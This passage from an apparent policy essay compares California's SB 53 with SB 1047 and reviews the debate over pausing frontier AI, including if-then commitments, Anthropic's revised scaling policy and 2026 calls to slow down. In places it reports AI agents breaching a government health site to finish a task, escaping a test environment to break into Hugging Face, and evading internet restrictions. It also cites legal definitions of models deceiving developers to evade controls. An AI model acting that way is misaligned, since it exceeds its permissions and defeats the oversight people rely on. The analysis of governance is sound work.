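| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
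| Internal use | Same assessment and ban as for release | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

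SB 53 omits SB 1047's main substantive rule, a ban on risky releases. A large developer must follow its own published safety plan and may not make materially false statements about it, but the law sets no minimum standard of safety for the plan.

The legislature also dropped several process rules. SB 53 does not require yearly audits or records that would let outsiders repeat a test. By a rough count, it fully meets five of Casper and colleagues' fifteen goals: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It partly meets three more. SB 1047 would have met the same five, plus the goals on shutdown procedures, access to documents and comparison in court. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, but it would probably have produced more evidence than SB 53, which he signed.

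SB 53 also has the gap that Newsom criticized in 2024, because it doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law. The new threshold is better designed in one respect, though, since it counts the computation used in later training.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The new law gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline, no new regulator, no duties for cloud providers and no whistleblower protection for contractors. But Anthropic wanted the law to go further by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules. In 2024 it had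 wanted an agency to be able to raise the threshold so that the law covered fewer models, but a year later it was worried that powerful models might escape coverage.

The veto of SB 1047 caused little delay, since the bill's main fines would have applied only to violations from January 2026, and SB 53 took effect that same year. The larger loss was that SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 would have.

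The fines are also small for the companies the law covers. The National Law Review gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that values its reputation might still take the law seriously, but the fine alone would hardly influence a decision about a model that cost $100 million to train.

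Other states have moved in the same direction. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with yearly outside audits. MultiState (October 2025) described New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores championed, as similar to SB 53. The act was then awaiting the governor's signature and has since become law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Developers have to register from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026). Registration is one of the fifteen goals that SB 53 does not meet.

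### What California can learn from the reports

SB 53's value as a source of evidence depends on which incidents developers must report. The late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone is killed or injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

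On a plain reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach under these rules. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and none of the published accounts suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case because the agents escaped from a test environment, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents had deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

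SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that copying some health statistics did not increase that risk. If it had lost that argument, it would have had to report the breach within 72 hours, whereas it took 29 days to contact the Australian government. But the report would have gone to California's attorney general, who would then have had to warn Australia.

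SB 53's incident reports leave out most of the minor accidents that could serve as early warnings, but the law may collect some of this information in another way. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Their published plans must also explain how they manage the risk that such a model will evade oversight. If an internal agent broke into a government website, the incident would be relevant to both the summaries and the plans, although the developer decides how to assess it.

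The public cannot check these summaries or the individual incident reports, because both are exempt from California's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes the exemption for the incident reports. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker. Most of what developers must publish is already familiar. They can use a system card to meet the duty to publish a transparency report, and Anthropic said in its endorsement that it and many other developers already followed the practices SB 53 requires. The law therefore adds most where a developer had been less open, or might have become less open under competitive pressure.

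The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes the website where developers submit their confidential reports, but gives no information about what they have sent. It is still unclear what the first reports contained and whether any of them changed a decision by a company or the state. Cal OES could help answer these questions, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many reports it received, what kinds of incident they described, and what officials did next.

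## Pausing now or pausing when tests show danger

SB 53 makes developers describe how they manage danger but lets them continue development. Some members of the AI safety community want development to slow down or stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

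That September the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a week of essays for and against a pause. Much of the disagreement was about what a pause would do in practice, and people who gave similar estimates of the danger could take opposite sides.

### The case for slowing down

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had already asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared extinction gave so little attention to slowing AI down. She wrote that people around her had spent about fifteen years on plans for a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed a slowdown as hopeless because it would require many people to cooperate. Her first guess was that some attempt to slow AI was probably worthwhile, though she didn't hold this view strongly. She was more confident that people should judge a slowdown by the same standard of ambition as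 the technical work.

Her main evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

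These cases show that commercial or scientific value does not make a technology inevitable. Restraint may still be unwise, and the vaccine ban may have led to many deaths. The pressure to keep up with competitors is also probably stronger in AI than it was in human cloning.

Grace also rejected the idea that a slowdown requires a world government. Researchers can move to safer projects, funders can stop paying for dangerous ones, and laboratories can agree on precautions in advance. She thought people in AI safety tended to treat any limited effect as no effect, for instance by calling a rule worthless because it would not stop every dangerous project.

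### Why a pause might backfire

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit AI group EleutherAI, argued in the Forum debate that a pause would probably make a catastrophe more likely. She said that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems, and that a pause would confine them to models no better than GPT-4. She also expected a pause to push research into secrecy or to countries with looser rules.

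Finally, she argues that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers can jump ahead as soon as the government lifts it. If the price of computation halved every two years, for example, the same budget would buy four times as much computation after a four-year pause, so the next models could be much more capable than the last ones. Society would then have less time to notice and fix problems than if AI had improved in small steps.

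One critic of this argument pointed out on the Forum that AI Impacts had looked for such a jump in the history of other technologies and found none. A pause that also covered chip production would reduce the problem but be much harder to negotiate. Belrose's point about research has held up better. Researchers could not have used GPT-4 to study how an agent breaks into a government website to finish a task, because it was not capable enough.

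Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted a pause but worried about getting only a partial one. He wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop improving general AI capabilities. He put the chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world above 10% if people developed powerful AI soon and in roughly the way they were going. But he thought a campaign might produce a pause in some countries while researchers moved to others, or a ban on large training runs while algorithms and chips kept improving. He also worried that a loosely enforced rule might stop only the developers who cared about safety.

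Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training models more advanced than the best of the day would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show the world that the threat was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI suggests that Karnofsky was right to worry about the second case.

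### How an if-then commitment works

In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR develop a compromise based on if-then commitments. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy contained such a commitment about catastrophic misuse, which had four parts:

- Capability: the model substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe, compared with what people can do using search engines and textbooks.
- Test: Anthropic checks for the capability at least every time the effective computation used in training (the amount adjusted for better algorithms) grows fourfold.
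- Protections: criminals are unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, and leading experts cannot get seriously dangerous help from the released version.
- Consequence: if the protections are missing, Anthropic delays the release or stops training more capable models.

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers first check what the model can do without safeguards. If it would help an attacker much more than a search engine would, Anthropic has to secure the weights and add safeguards against misuse. Experts then spend dozens of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. If they succeed, Anthropic cannot release the model until it has fixed the problem. If the weights are not secure enough, Anthropic has to stop scaling up.

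Anthropic reached this point in May 2025. It turned on the stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The protections were ready, so the company did not have to pause.

### A promise for people who disagree

Karnofsky hoped that people with very different estimates of the risk could support such promises. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far away can agree to pause under certain conditions, since they don't expect those conditions to arise soon. Someone more worried gets better protections now and wider agreement that a pause could be justified. People who believe safety research needs more capable models can keep building them in the meantime.

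In terms of the two-period model, an if-then commitment means waiting for evidence but deciding in advance how to respond to it. This addresses the fear that a government or company that waits will later refuse to act. But it works only if the tests reveal the danger in time and the developer keeps its commitment.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, thought that very good policies of this kind could reduce the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold, for example from 10% to 1%. He agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call a company responsible if it imposed a 1% risk of extinction. He did not see the policies as a replacement for regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee those that did. He supported them partly because he expected them to make good laws easier to pass, and said he would otherwise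 have had significant reservations.

Critics doubted this from the start. One wrote in 2023 that politicians had become much more receptive than the policy's designers had assumed, and that a weak promise from companies might use up politicians' willingness to act. The critic also objected that the policy let developers continue until a test showed that a model was dangerous, rather than requiring them to show first that it was safe.

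### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low from what Anthropic plans to do itself. Anthropic now publishes reports on how dangerous its models are and a roadmap of its safety goals, but it no longer has to pause if it misses those goals.

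Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision. He is married to the company's president, so he has a financial interest in its success. He gave his reasons in a long post, and many of them would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

Karnofsky thinks the original designers were wrong to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. A company can lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its stronger protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort to find out, including a randomised trial. A pause during that period would have been hard to justify to outsiders, and he expected them to see it as a false alarm.

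The early policy also set goals without regard to whether anyone could achieve them. Once its models reached the next levels of capability, Anthropic would have had to protect their weights from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years. By contrast, the goal of stopping people from tricking models into helping with biological weapons was difficult but feasible. He thinks the policy led Anthropic to make much more progress on this goal, because staff in many departments knew the company had publicly committed to it.

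The policy may also have distorted the company's safety work. Security staff concentrated on preventing the theft of weights, and Karnofsky worries that they neglected less interesting improvements that would have protected the company more generally. This resembles 1a3orn's story about Alice, although here the company had written the rule itself. Staff also felt pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because crossing it could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he does not think staff made any unreasonable judgements.

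His other reasons are about competition. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, other companies would see an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He wrote that slowing down to meet the security goals might be a good idea if the rest of the industry did the same, but he did not find that plausible.

Competition therefore seems to have been the deciding reason Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The commitment did have design problems, but Anthropic could have addressed them by setting more achievable goals, or by having an outside judge decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and still kept some promise to stop. Karnofsky accepts that it could be right for a company to stop on its own in some future situation, but he does not think anyone can yet describe that situation well enough to promise to stop when it arises.

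### A commitment that the company can rewrite

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. METR's original proposal also included an escape clause, which let a developer continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks, provided it admitted openly that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky preferred to change the policy before Anthropic needed such a clause. He expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could drop promises that became inconvenient.

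Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was not reassured. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He compared the revision to a website promising never to share its users' private messages, then changing its privacy policy a week later and sharing them. The change might be legal, but the users would be right to feel misled.

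In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. In 2026 he replied to Habryka that he had been describing what the policy required at the time, and that it had only ever been likely to work if governments turned it into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

Habryka's comparison is persuasive evidence of how people understood the promise. But a promise may still influence a company that can rewrite it, as the work on biological misuse shows. Breaking the promise is embarrassing, and this revision took about a year of effort. Such a promise is least reliable when keeping it would be very expensive, and a long pause is about the most expensive thing a frontier developer could promise.

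Another critic argued that if fear of a pause distorts a company's judgement of its own models, as Karnofsky had described, the company may be unable to govern itself at all. Anthropic had instead removed the requirement to pause. It also plans to have outsiders review its risk reports, but requires this only for extremely capable models. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the problem to the companies, which strengthens the critics' case for binding rules.

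### Would a campaign to slow AI have done better?

Habryka thinks the mistake began about three years earlier, when the AI safety community had to choose a strategy. He and others wanted to tell politicians that AI was already moving too fast and press for laws to slow it directly. The rest preferred to ask for conditional promises and build the evaluations that would trigger them. He estimates that about 60% of the community's talent and funding went towards the second plan, though other researchers thought he was exaggerating.

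He thinks the plan has failed. Governments have not adopted laws under which a failed test triggers a restriction, and the few organisations that tried conditional promises regretted them. He thinks humanity would have been better off pausing in 2023, but that putting much effort into a sudden worldwide halt would have been a waste of time because it never seemed feasible to him. He uses "slowdown" to mean measures such as liability for harm, taxes on chips, and limits on new data centres, which would gradually make a longer stop possible.

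Karnofsky replied that political will for an immediate slowdown had been even weaker, and that he had seen roughly no appetite for laws to bring one about. He therefore thought the events of recent years were stronger evidence against campaigning for a pause than against conditional commitments. He also thought a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause when Anthropic's original policy implied one, because researchers would have lost the chance to study better models while the risk of catastrophe would hardly have fallen.

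The laws that passed support Karnofsky's view. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety plans much like the ones companies had already adopted voluntarily. Habryka cites SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for harm, as a sign that direct regulation came close. But that bill also relied on written safety protocols, and the governor vetoed it.

However, this record cannot show what would have happened if most of the community had campaigned for a slowdown. Karnofsky mostly treats political will as something a company has to adapt to, while Habryka thinks the community could have created more of it. One commenter accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of helping to keep political will low by repeatedly dismissing a pause in his essays.

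### Calls to slow down in 2026

Other campaigners had continued to ask for an outright stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The call had more than 50,000 signatures by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. This prohibition would be conditional too, but developers would have to stop until others were convinced that superintelligence was safe, whereas Anthropic's original policy let development continue until a test found a danger.

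On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for help in slowing down. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days after the letter was published, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

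The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The proposal responds to the problem that had led Anthropic to drop its promise. A company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals will do the same, and only governments can make the rivals slow down.

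OpenAI did stop some of its work without that assurance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After an agent got round internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

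These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop even though its competitors may not. They are weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because OpenAI stopped after accidents and decided for itself when to resume. Karnofsky had predicted that no written policy would make a frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and neither pause contradicts that prediction.

### Amodei's two essays

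In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei still thought transparency laws were the right place to start. By September he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One reason was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He had also come to see politics as far too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

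*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the September essay appeared on a Saturday and that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

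In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) then proposed five principles for a law (summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

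The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The fifth principle would have an agency set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety.

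This last principle is an if-then commitment that the company could not rewrite. Habryka had declared such commitments dead earlier in the year, but Amodei now wants the government to impose them on everyone, which is roughly what Christiano had hoped for in 2023. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made a similar proposal on the same day. They suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving that their safeguards work before they cross each one.

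However, Amodei still gives no values for the thresholds, the hardest part of the 2023 policy, so nobody can say which model would cross one. If the agency had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it, it would face the gap in evidence that Karnofsky described. Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe would avoid this problem, but might block harmless models.

### What the laboratories have done themselves

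Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue, partly offsetting the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

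Anthropic slowed down on its own nine months after it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. This is some evidence that a company can be cautious without a binding promise. But Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic is free to end them. It also has new investors to satisfy since its shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic has also adopted its own version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. In a scathing critique, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's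 offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of models to reach the level he fears once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei's approach requires him to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, an assumption Mowshowitz doubts. Anthropic tries to set an example that other companies will copy, but to stay influential it has to compete with them, which encourages everyone to go faster. If its standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz thinks, the example may not be worth the extra speed.

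### Who has changed position

Amodei and Altman have changed their positions the most. Amodei went from asking for transparency to asking for a regulator that can block training, mainly because he thinks capabilities are now advancing faster than protections. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI development, said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He now thinks developers may have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

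Neither supports a full stop. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes it can be built safely. But Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

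Clark's position is harder to establish. His company, Anthropic, now supports a regulator that could refuse permission for training, which is close to the licensing he opposed in 2024, but this does not show that he has changed his mind. His worry that governments never give back such powers applies to Amodei's proposal as much as to earlier ones. Amodei would limit the law to frontier companies, but he has not said when the regulator's powers should end.

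David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology and is not part of the AI safety community, calls the plan regulatory capture because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators while start-ups cannot. He is especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies addresses much of this concern, but a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier would still have to pay these costs. The exemption also leaves the gap Newsom complained about when he vetoed SB 1047, since a small company's model could be dangerous too.
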